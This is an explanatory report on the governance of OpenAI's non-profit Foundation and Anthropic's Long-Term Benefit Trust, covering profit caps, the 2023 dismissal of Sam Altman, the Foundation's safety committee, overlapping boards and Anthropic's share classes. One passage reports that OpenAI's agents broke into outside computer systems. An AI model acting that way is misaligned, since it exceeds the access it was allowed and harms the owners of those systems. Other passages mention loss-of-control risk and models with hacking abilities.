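OpenAI never disclosed the full list of caps, so any comparison needs assumptions. The table below uses these:

- OpenAI pays out its whole value to its owners on one date, and nobody has received anything before.
- Under the old terms, everyone with a target shares the money in proportion until all the targets are met. The rest goes to the non-profit.
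- One version of the old terms keeps the targets at $275 billion. The other raises them to $1.7 trillion, which is what ten annual increases of 20% would do. OpenAI could also have reached about that total by raising $200 billion from new investors with caps of seven times.
- Under the new terms, the Foundation owns either 26% or, after OpenAI has sold more shares, 20%. The warrant is left out because its terms are secret.

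| Value paid out | Old terms, $275 billion in targets | Old terms, $1.7 trillion in targets | New terms, 26% | New terms, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $231 billion (46%) | $11 billion (2%) | $130 billion | $100 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion (95%) | $3.3 trillion (67%) | $1.3 trillion | $1 trillion |
| $30 trillion | $29.7 trillion (99%) | $28.3 trillion (94%) | $7.8 trillion | $6 trillion |

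The 20% figure is plausible. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* put the Foundation's stake at over $180 billion after a funding round in early 2026. Verdict reports that the round valued OpenAI at $840 billion, counting all the shares it might have to issue, so the stake was a little over 21%.

If OpenAI is worth $500 billion, it is unclear which terms are better for the non-profit. The $275 billion in targets leaves out investors who arrived after 2023, and Obsolete counts $26.6 billion of investment that OpenAI might have had to pay back if it had kept the caps. If those investors had accepted caps of seven times, they would have added nearly $190 billion to the targets, and the non-profit's share would have fallen from $231 billion to about $43 billion. If the company had ended up worth less than the targets, the non-profit would have received only its 2%, so the new terms protect it much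 better in that case.

At a value of $30 trillion, the old terms give the non-profit nearly everything and the new ones give it a quarter or less, so the details hardly matter. The figure is close to the $30.9 trillion that Obsolete derives from the economist Anton Korinek's work on the value of AGI. OpenAI designed the cap with this sort of outcome in mind, though no company has ever been worth anything like that much and it would be silly to treat the figure as a forecast.

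If OpenAI reached $5 trillion after ten years of increases, the old terms would still have been about three times as good for the non-profit. After 15 years, the targets would have reached $4.2 trillion, leaving the non-profit about $860 billion, less than it would get from a 20% stake. Critics who compare the new terms with the original 2019 promise therefore blame the recapitalisation for some of what the non-profit had already lost in 2023.

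The warrant would narrow the gap. At a valuation of $5 trillion, it could bring the Foundation shares worth "hundreds of billions of dollars", according to a report in The Information cited by Obsolete. But to match the old terms at $30 trillion, it would have to raise the Foundation's stake from 20% to more than 90%, and nothing OpenAI has said suggests that it would. OpenAI says the Foundation is "positioned to be the single largest long-term beneficiary" of its success, but that only requires the Foundation to end up with more than Microsoft.

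### Did OpenAI have to remove the caps?

OpenAI mainly argues that it needed the money. In a letter obtained by Obsolete, it told California's attorney general that "many potential investors" had declined to join recent funding rounds because of its non-profit governance. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, had promised $40 billion, and *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit* reports that half depended on the restructuring and the end of the caps. SoftBank approved the last $22.5 billion days before OpenAI completed the exchange, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025).

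OpenAI's later fundraising and spending fit this account. In March 2026 it closed a funding round of $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion (OpenAI, 2026). It was on track to spend $45 billion more than it earned that year, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). Donations could not have covered that shortfall, and investors who can buy uncapped shares in Anthropic have little reason to accept a cap at OpenAI.

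Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, argued that a cap of 100 times "does not really constrain" OpenAI's ability to raise funds. He is probably right about that cap, since hardly any investor in a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars expects such a return. His argument is less convincing for the later caps of around seven times, because venture-capital funds rely on a few large successes to pay for their many failures.

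Still, the evidence that OpenAI needed to remove the caps is weaker than the company makes it sound. The complaint in the letter was about the company's governance as a whole, not only the caps. SoftBank's condition shows that it wanted the caps gone, but a large investor will ask for whatever it thinks it can get, and nobody knows whether SoftBank would have invested anyway. OpenAI could also have offered new investors higher caps, or no caps, while keeping the old ones for Microsoft and the others who had already agreed to them. That might have been awkward to negotiate, since the restructuring needed Microsoft's consent, but it would have cost the non-profit less.

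Altman gave a different reason in May 2025, saying that the capped structure had suited a time when one developer seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not "a world of many great AGI companies". If several companies share the market, none is likely to make the gigantic profits the cap was meant to limit. This is a decent argument that the cap had become less important, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that investors refused to accept it. As Obsolete points out, the caps cost investors money only if OpenAI does extremely well. Investors had little reason to fight over them unless they thought such success likely, in which case they were asking for money that would have gone to the non-profit.

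### Was the non-profit fairly paid?

*Built to benefit everyone*, by the chair of OpenAI's board (Taylor, 2025), stresses that the non-profit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Under the old terms it had to wait until everybody else had been paid, and it had only about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025. A charity that wants to prepare society for AGI can do more with $130 billion of shares now than with a promise of trillions after AGI arrives. The non-profit's stake was also worth more than many people had expected. In January 2025 the press reported that it would be worth about $30 billion.

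Critics reply that even $130 billion may be too low a price. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a deal at fair market value would have left the non-profit with over half the company, as Transformer reports. The 46% in the table's first row is weak support for this, because it falls sharply once later investors are included. A better argument for his view is that the non-profit's old right to everything above a threshold was valuable even while the company was below it, because the company might yet pass it. An owner who sells such a right should be paid for that chance. The non-profit did get the warrant, a similar right, but it expires after 15 years and takes effect only at a much higher company value.

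A reader's comment on *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Mowshowitz's essay on the deal, makes the best short case for the other side. The non-profit may have a smaller share, but the company will be bigger if the restructuring lets OpenAI expand faster. This could well be right if OpenAI would otherwise have run out of money. But if OpenAI would have reached $5 trillion anyway, it would need to be worth three to five times that under the new terms for a 20% stake to leave the non-profit as well off, before counting the warrant.

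Not For Private Gain adds that the warrant's deadline gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when caution might be better for the public. The group is right about this incentive, but the old terms created a similar one, because each year of delay added 20% to what investors were owed ahead of the non-profit.

On the public figures, the non-profit gave up most of its claim on the company's profits in the event of extraordinary success, in return for a much safer claim if the company does only ordinarily well. This is a strange trade for a charity whose purpose was to make sure that extraordinary success benefited everyone, though it might be sensible for a hospital or university with bills to pay. It would be less strange if the caps really were about to leave the company short of money.

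Outsiders can't settle the matter, because the caps and the warrant's terms remain largely undisclosed. OpenAI says the Foundation's directors took advice from independent financial advisers and approved the deal unanimously. In its agreement with OpenAI, the California Attorney General's office based its decision not to object on OpenAI's own representation that the exchange was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the non-profit. Musk's lawsuit might have tested that claim, but the jury found he had sued too late and the judge dismissed the case, according to WPXI's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*.

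## Can OpenAI's non-profit overrule its business?

OpenAI's non-profit controlled the company as well as having a claim on its profits. Until the recapitalisation, its board could overrule the managers on anything, or replace them. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him had agreed to leave the board.

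### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked for OpenAI. The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher in AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to dismiss Altman, and four votes were enough. Investors had no say in the decision, and even Microsoft had no seat on the board.

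The board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, and that this made it hard for the directors to do their job. It gave no examples. It named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive, and it warned Microsoft only just before the public found out. The directors also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned the same day.

Investors and staff spent the weekend pressing the directors to take Altman back, but on Sunday night the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Microsoft's Satya Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group there. By Monday most of OpenAI's employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the whole board resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for them all. More than 700 of about 770 people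 eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever, who said he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

The employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and nobody would have paid that much for a lab without most of its researchers. Getting Altman back was the best way to save the sale, though many of the staff probably also admired him.

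Late on Tuesday the directors gave in. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, who became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, when OpenAI also added three new directors. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI Board of Directors* (2024) lists the seven members at that point. D'Angelo is the only director who voted for the dismissal and still has a seat.

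Sworn testimony for Musk's lawsuit has corrected parts of the early accounts of Altman's firing. In November 2023 the press speculated that a scientific breakthrough had alarmed the directors. Sutskever's deposition, from October 2025, is mostly about Altman's honesty. He had sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying to his executives and setting them against each other. Most of the screenshots in it came from Murati, who soon signed the letter calling for Altman's return. Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until Altman's friends no longer had a majority on the board. He kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the problem disappear. He also said he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

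WilmerHale, a law firm that the new board hired to review Altman's firing, reached a similar conclusion about the cause in March 2024. It attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It found that the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required it to remove him. OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

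Honesty and safety may not be entirely separate issues, though. Toner has since said that the directors learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman gave them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the board could not have overseen safety properly, whether or not it had a complaint about any particular product.

### Was it the structure or the board?

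People who think the structure failed point out that the board had all the legal power it needed and still lost. A lab also needs staff, computing power and the right to use its models. OpenAI's staff could leave, and Microsoft supplied the computing power and held a licence to much of the technology. Nadella said that week that Microsoft could carry on the work if OpenAI disappeared. The non-profit could not stop Altman from rebuilding the lab at Microsoft with the same people after it dismissed him. Its directors had to choose between taking him back and controlling a company with almost no staff.

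According to the employees' letter, the directors had told executives that the destruction of the company "would be consistent with the mission". That is a respectable position for a charity's board, though it would sound mad coming from a company's, because a charity ought to close a business that endangers its purpose. But closing OpenAI would have achieved very little if Microsoft had hired all its staff the following week.

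Others blame the directors, who explained almost nothing to the staff or to Microsoft, appointed two interim chief executives in three days, and relied on a memo whose claims Sutskever had not fully checked. He later testified that the process was rushed and that the board was inexperienced. Companies do sometimes dismiss founders for dishonesty, and most employees usually complain but stay. If the directors had published even a few pages of the memo, Murati might have found it harder to change sides, because much of the evidence came from her.

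The directors' mistakes probably explain why they lost so quickly and completely, but not why Microsoft's offer was such an effective threat, and a better-prepared board would have faced the same offer. A competent board could perhaps have replaced an untruthful chief executive with an equally ambitious one, because the share sale could then have gone ahead. It is much harder to imagine a board surviving a decision that cost employees most of their wealth, such as refusing to sell a profitable model because it was too dangerous. The non-profit existed to make that sort of decision, but nothing in 2023 suggests that the staff would have accepted it. They would have more to lose today, since their shares no longer have a cap.

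### The plan to end non-profit control

A year after the dismissal, OpenAI proposed to end the non-profit's control. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on 9 October 2024 in response to news of the idea, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI published the plan that December. A new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", as quoted in Not For Private Gain. The non-profit would have become a very rich charity that owned shares in the company and hired its own staff to do charitable work in health care, education and science.

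OpenAI dropped its plan to end the non-profit's control on 5 May 2025. Taylor, the board's chair, wrote that the board made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. In a letter to employees published with Taylor's note, Altman promised that the non-profit's control "will not change". He also recommended the public benefit corporation form on the ground that xAI used it, but xAI had dropped it a year earlier. *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control* (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025) rightly called the decision a reversal.

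OpenAI and Jennings's office differ a little on how voluntary the change of plan was. OpenAI describes a "constructive dialogue" with the attorneys general, while Jennings's office says the company changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" by her and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta. Jennings's version is easier to believe, even though officials like to take credit for such changes, because OpenAI had spent months arguing for the original plan and needed both officials not to object.

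OpenAI's directors may also have had a self-interested reason to want the non-profit in charge. In February 2025 Musk led a group that offered $97.4 billion for the non-profit's assets. That month, OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the non-profit to fend off a hostile takeover, according to a Financial Times report cited in Not For Private Gain. Technology founders often use such rights to keep control of their companies. The rights protect whoever sits on the non-profit's board from the other shareholders, which helps the mission only if those directors care more about it than the shareholders do.

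Fortune (2025) argued that the new arrangement had only hidden the conflict between OpenAI's charitable mission and its commercial product until the next crisis.

### What the Foundation can do now

The detailed terms appeared in October 2025, in a memorandum the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI and in a parallel statement from Delaware. Not For Private Gain compared these terms with the old structure and the abandoned plan. The table summarizes its findings on control.

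| | Before October 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the business | The non-profit's board | The company's board | The company's board |
| Who chooses the company's directors | The non-profit's board was in charge itself | Shareholders, with the non-profit in a minority | The Foundation |
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
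| Who can halt a release on safety grounds | The non-profit's board | The company's board | The Foundation's safety committee, as well as the company |
| Who governs AGI | The non-profit | The company | The company, subject to the safety powers |

The Foundation's Class N shares give its board the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and the Foundation can remove them at any time. These rights last as long as it keeps the shares, and only its own board can decide to give them up. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, to sell itself or most of its assets, or to give any other shareholder a vote on appointing directors.

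The other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that they could use this power against directors they think take the mission too seriously. That would be hard, because the Foundation owns about a fifth of the shares. If it voted against a removal, more than four-fifths of all the other shares would have to be voted in favor. Even if the removal succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

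This power over directors is still poorly suited to changing a single decision. The old non-profit's board managed the business, but today the Foundation cannot veto a product, a price or a lobbying campaign when safety is not at issue. It would have to persuade the company's directors or replace them.

The company's certificate of incorporation requires its directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. This is much stronger than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation's directors to balance shareholders' interests with other interests.

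However, the rule covers less than the officials' announcements suggest. The Delaware Department of Justice wrote of the mission's "ongoing primacy" throughout OpenAI, and California Attorney General Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions his office had secured would ensure that charitable assets serve their intended purpose. Outside safety and security, the company remains free to balance profit against mission, and Not For Private Gain gives lobbying as an example of a decision on which the two might conflict. The agreement does not define "safety and security issues", except to include everything the safety committee does. So it is unclear whether the rule covers, say, a decision to use scarce computing power for a bigger model instead of giving it to the safety researchers who asked for it.

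Directors who consider only the mission might also sincerely approve a risky release. In his May 2025 letter, Altman counted ChatGPT's popularity among the "most direct fulfillments of our mission". A director who agrees with him could conclude that delay harms humanity. The rule excludes one bad reason for releasing a dangerous model, but it cannot ensure that directors are cautious.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even when the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. A contract with the company gives the committee what the California agreement calls "an effective approval right" over safety and security matters. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, joined the committee in 2024 and now leads it. Altman was a member when Kolter joined, according to OpenAI, but left later that year.

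On paper, the non-profit can overrule the business on the decision that matters most. A resolution of 15 September 2024 sets out the committee's authority in full, but it is secret. OpenAI has to tell California in advance about any material change to that authority.

Part-time directors cannot test a frontier model themselves, and Not For Private Gain has urged the Foundation to give the committee full-time staff and outside experts. The agreement makes this fairly easy because the company must lend the Foundation, free of charge, the employees, models and research it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what it needs, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation would therefore be largely to blame for a weak committee. One drawback is that borrowed employees will want to return to their jobs at the company.

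**Notice to regulators.** The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or a reduction in its own special rights. The same rule applies to moving either headquarters out of the state, which has more to do with California's economy than with safety. Three weeks is not long to examine the sale of one of the world's most valuable companies, but the period begins only when OpenAI has supplied all the material facts, and the Foundation pays for any experts the attorney general hires. OpenAI does not have to give notice before it releases a model, but officials can ask about releases at regular meetings. Senior people from the company must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year.

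The chair of the safety committee cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. Within a year, the Foundation also had to have a second director who served only the non-profit. The Foundation's other directors could sit on both boards.

### Nine of eleven directors sit on both boards

In June 2026 the Foundation had eight directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI says it wanted to avoid "fragmented governance" and to have the mission and commercial success advance together. Two boards in conflict could indeed paralyse a company. But the Foundation's power to overrule the company is useful only when the two boards disagree, and they seldom will with so many of the same people on both.

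In July the OpenAI Foundation announced two more directors for both boards: David Vélez, who founded the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the American bank BNY. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, linked their arrival to a possible stock-market listing in 2027. Both have experience that a company going public needs (Vince was once Goldman Sachs's chief risk officer), but neither has a background in AI safety.

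On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. He is not a member of the company's board, but he can observe it without a vote.

| 2026 | Foundation directors | Also on the company's board | Foundation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 8 | 7 | 1 (13%) |
| After Vélez and Vince joined | 10 | 9 | 1 (10%) |
| After Christiano joined | 11 | 9 | 2 (18%) |

Christiano was appointed seven weeks before the deadline. The California agreement required "at least one current" director besides Kolter to serve only the non-profit, and OpenAI had said that a second Foundation director would "transition" to that role. If one of the seven existing directors had left the company's board and nobody else had joined, two of the eight Foundation directors would have served only the non-profit. OpenAI instead added Christiano and kept all seven on both boards. Delaware's version of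 the condition requires only two separate directors, so this was almost certainly enough to comply.

If Kolter and Christiano became convinced that the company's board was neglecting safety and wanted the Foundation to replace it, they would need a simple majority of the Foundation's eleven voting directors, or six votes. Four of those votes would have to come from people who also sit on the company's board and would be voting to remove it.

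Members who don't also sit on the company's board are better represented on the safety committee, but still a minority. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* reported in November 2025 that Kolter's three colleagues on the committee also sat on the company's board. Inside Philanthropy names two of the members as D'Angelo and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who ran the National Security Agency. If none of the four has left, Christiano's arrival brings the committee to five, three of whom are also directors of the company.

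Christiano is nonetheless more than a token appointment. Until 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. He also helped develop the human-feedback training behind ChatGPT and has evaluated frontier models for the US government. He remains a government adviser but will recuse himself in that role from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), his rough personal estimate of the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI is 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He does not think the industry, "including OpenAI", is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

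He joined when OpenAI was under renewed scrutiny because its agents had broken into outside computer systems, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), so the announcement was good publicity. His appointment also gave the committee a member who can understand the technical evidence and has already said in public that it alarms him. If he resigned in protest, it would draw wide attention, which may well give him more influence than his one vote.

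### Directors' outside interests

Overlapping boards would matter less if the directors had nothing to gain from the company's growth. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. The board itself decides who meets this definition. On its website, OpenAI describes every Foundation director it lists except Altman as independent, including Taylor and D'Angelo.

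*Musk v. Altman* brought some of the directors' outside interests into the open, and *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign document that critics published on the first anniversary of the California agreement, collects them:

- **Cerebras.** OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with this chip maker about two months after the agreement. Altman, D'Angelo and Brockman all own shares in it personally.
- **Helion.** Altman holds about $1.7 billion of this nuclear-fusion company, which has been negotiating to sell power to OpenAI.
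- **Sierra.** Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, is chief executive of this AI start-up, which is one of OpenAI's commercial partners.

The Report Card puts Altman's total stake in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion, and calls this "a pattern of self-dealing". That goes further than the facts it lists, which do not show that OpenAI got a bad price. A director can own part of a supplier without OpenAI overpaying, particularly if he stays out of the negotiations. The conflicts are still real, because someone who owns shares in a chip company gains when OpenAI buys more chips, and OpenAI buys more chips when it trains and releases more models. D'Angelo's case seems the most awkward, because he sits on the committee that can stop a release.

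Adebayo Ogunlesi, another director on both boards, runs the investment firm Global Infrastructure Partners and is a senior managing director at its owner, BlackRock, according to The Information. That is a reason to ask whether his firm has dealings with OpenAI. But a job in an industry that might profit from AI is not in itself a documented conflict. If it were, OpenAI would struggle to find directors who knew much about business.

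### The critics' one-year assessment

The Report Card concludes that OpenAI's overall structure met the minimum requirements for non-profit control but not their intent, and the numbers support this. It gives OpenAI lower marks for safety, though its assessment there is sometimes careless.

They write that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams "since" the restructuring, but the closures they describe span roughly two years and began well before the agreement, when OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024. They also write that OpenAI removed safety from its mission. OpenAI did drop the word from a mission statement, but the Delaware Department of Justice describes the non-profit's purpose as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI, and the agreements preserve the mission in the certificate of incorporation. Finally, they claim that the California agreement requires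 the Foundation to staff the safety committee properly. That would be a good requirement, but the agreement only entitles the Foundation to ask the company for help.

OpenAI does not seem to have replied to the Report Card. On its website, it defends the overlapping boards on the grounds that separate boards would fragment the company's governance. When the OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment, it added that its governance is stronger "with people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". That principle is sensible, and it also supports appointing several more such people.

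### Has the committee stopped anything?

Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that his committee can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He would not say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

OpenAI slowed or withheld two important models in 2026, and public accounts attribute both decisions to the company's own staff. In August it paused some work on Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI To Slow Down Astra Model Release Over ‘Critical’ Cyber Capabilities* attributes that conclusion to executives, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, also presents the pause as OpenAI's own decision. In late September the company delayed GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised security concerns. Beaumont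 (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying it "didn't quite meet the bar". None of these reports credits the committee with either decision.

The committee may still have played a part in both delays. Managers who know that it can reject a model have a reason to hold the model back first, and Kolter may have asked for both delays in private. But the committee has the right to approve releases, so it presumably consented when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, and the public has not seen its reasoning. Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, that Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's security incidents, and that OpenAI did not answer when TechCrunch asked what he thought of the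 company's response to them.

When managers delay their own models, nobody needs to overrule them. The committee's power would matter if the managers wanted to release a model and the committee thought they should not. There is no public record of that happening. Either the two have always agreed, or they have disagreed in private, or the committee has never pushed hard enough to find out whether it could overrule the managers.

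Christiano wrote when he joined that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Nobody outside OpenAI can apply that standard to his own committee while its decisions stay secret. As a modest remedy, Not For Private Gain has suggested that the attorneys general require the committee to record its important decisions in writing as it makes them, with evidence that it considered only the mission. The public still would not see these records, but a regulator could at least check whether the committee had ever blocked anything.

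## Does Anthropic's trust bind the company more tightly?

Most of the people who could overrule OpenAI's business also sit on the business's board. Anthropic tried to avoid this overlap by using outsiders. It has no non-profit parent, but a Long-Term Benefit Trust with seats for five trustees who do not manage the company. Their job is to choose most of the company's directors, picking people who will take the public purpose seriously when it conflicts with profit.

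### How the Trust began

Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023, at the close of a fundraising round. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company expected to reach "key junctures" when its decisions would have consequences far beyond the company. It wanted its directors to have a reason to weigh the public interest at those moments, so it created a new class of shares, Class T, for the Trust alone. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described it as remarkable that the founders were "ceding control of their corporate board" to outside experts.

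The number of directors the Trust could elect rose over time and as Anthropic raised more money, and was due to reach a majority by 2027. One of the Trust's early choices, in 2025, was Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings.

The trustees also choose new trustees. In 2026 they appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, according to Anthropic. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists three others serving that October: Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national-security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. In January, Anthropic (2026) had announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, but he was not among the four.

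Shah is the only one of the five original trustees still serving. Paul Christiano, another of the five, left in 2024 and is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and its current membership fits that description. Bernanke hardly needs Anthropic's approval, which is an advantage in a supervisor, but he and his colleagues will have to rely on others to tell them whether a model is dangerous.

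### Five classes of shares and seven directors

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before its stock-market listing, divides the company's shares into five classes.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
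| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the directors, with no general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The founders' Class F share decides almost everything that shareholders vote on, apart from the Trust's directors. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so any four of the seven can direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If no four agree, the share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares, which leaves the decision to investors. The founders also own Class A shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts each founder's personal holding at 1.6% of the total vote after the listing, which,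 with the Class F share, gives the seven of them about 61%. They could give away nearly all of their personal shares and still have a majority.

As La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* explains, the Trust elects three of the board's seven directors on its own. Shareholders, in practice the founders, elect another three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person, and the founders will probably control the committee. Press reports usually say that the Trust elects four directors, which overstates its power.

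Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have only independent directors on its nominating committee, but it exempts "controlled companies". According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic counts as one because the Trust has so much power over its board. Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, on the committee. The Trust's power over the board therefore allows a founder to help decide whether the Trust gets its fourth director.

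### If the trustees want to stop a release

Suppose Anthropic finishes a model that would bring in several billion dollars a quarter. The Trust's directors think it is too dangerous to release, and the founders think the safeguards are good enough.

The trustees cannot stop the release themselves. They have no vote on products and, according to NDTV Profit, no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. The board decides, and four of its seven votes are enough. If the three directors whom only the Trust elects vote to hold the model back and the three whom the founders elect vote to release it, the seventh director breaks the tie.

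If she votes to stop, the board can order the managers not to release the model. The founders cannot use their 50.1% to overturn this decision, because in Delaware the board runs the business and shareholders cannot make it launch a product. The founders also cannot remove her without the Trust. If Dario Amodei refused to obey, the same four directors could dismiss him as chief executive.

**If she votes to release the model,** the company releases it, and the trustees can do very little. They could replace their own three directors, but those three already agree with them. They need the committee's consent to replace the seventh director, and the founders have no reason to let the committee give it. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told La Nación that trustees who disagree with the board "may not be able to remove a majority".

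A lot therefore depends on who gets the seventh seat. The founders cannot install a friend on their own, because the Trust nominates the candidate. But the committee can repeatedly reject candidates who seem likely to defy the founders, so the seat will probably go to somebody both sides like. That is a sensible way to pick a tie-breaker for ordinary business, but it is badly suited to finding someone who will stand up to seven founders with billions of dollars at stake.

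The founders could also threaten to leave and take the researchers with them, as Altman's supporters did at OpenAI. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that after that episode, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not. That answer suited nervous investors, but it is less reassuring to anyone who wants the Trust to be able to remove a reckless chief executive.

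#### Who can override the Trust?

Even a four-to-three vote in the Trust's favour might not be final. Anthropic's outside lawyers described the Trust's original terms in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The trustees could amend those terms together with the shareholders or, until the Trust gained its majority on the board, with the directors. A large enough majority of shareholders could also amend them without the trustees' consent.

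The lawyers called this last power a "failsafe" against the trustees and said the required majority would grow as the company's technology became more powerful, but they did not give the percentage. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 forum post, complained that outsiders could not tell whether the Trust had any real power without knowing how easily shareholders could take it away.

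It is reasonable for someone to be able to overrule the trustees, since only trustees elect other trustees, and a foolish or captured group could do a great deal of damage to the company and its mission. But it matters who holds that power. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, concludes that the founders and employees hold it together, with the employees presumably voting through their Class E shares.

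This arrangement is better than letting outside investors decide. Many of Anthropic's staff joined because they worry about AI, and a founder who needed their votes would have to persuade them that the trustees were wrong. If the staff refused, the Trust's decision would stand. But they would be voting on a release that could raise the value of their own shares. OpenAI's employees faced a similar choice in 2023, with a share sale pending, and nearly all of them sided with the chief executive.

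### What the Trust has done so far

The trustees have appointed directors, but no public account shows them removing one, blocking a release or making Anthropic give up a large sum for its mission. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told La Nación that the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

The trustees have had at least one good opportunity to object. Anthropic consults them about changes to its safety policy, and in February 2026 it dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. If they opposed the change, they did so in private, but they may have thought it was sensible.

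The trustees' choice of directors has also drawn criticism. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, an online discussion of Anthropic's ethics, summarises one critic's argument that the Trust and the board are weak and opaque, and that at least one director the Trust appointed has shown no visible concern about catastrophic risks. Defenders of the Trust answer that formal power matters more than the founders' informal influence. The trustees may listen to the founders' advice on appointments, but they are free to ignore it for three of the board seats.

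The board now has a safety and risk committee with two members, according to KSL. They are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, who worked in the Trump White House. Neither is an AI researcher, but running a company whose products regulators can refuse to approve may have given Narasimhan relevant experience.

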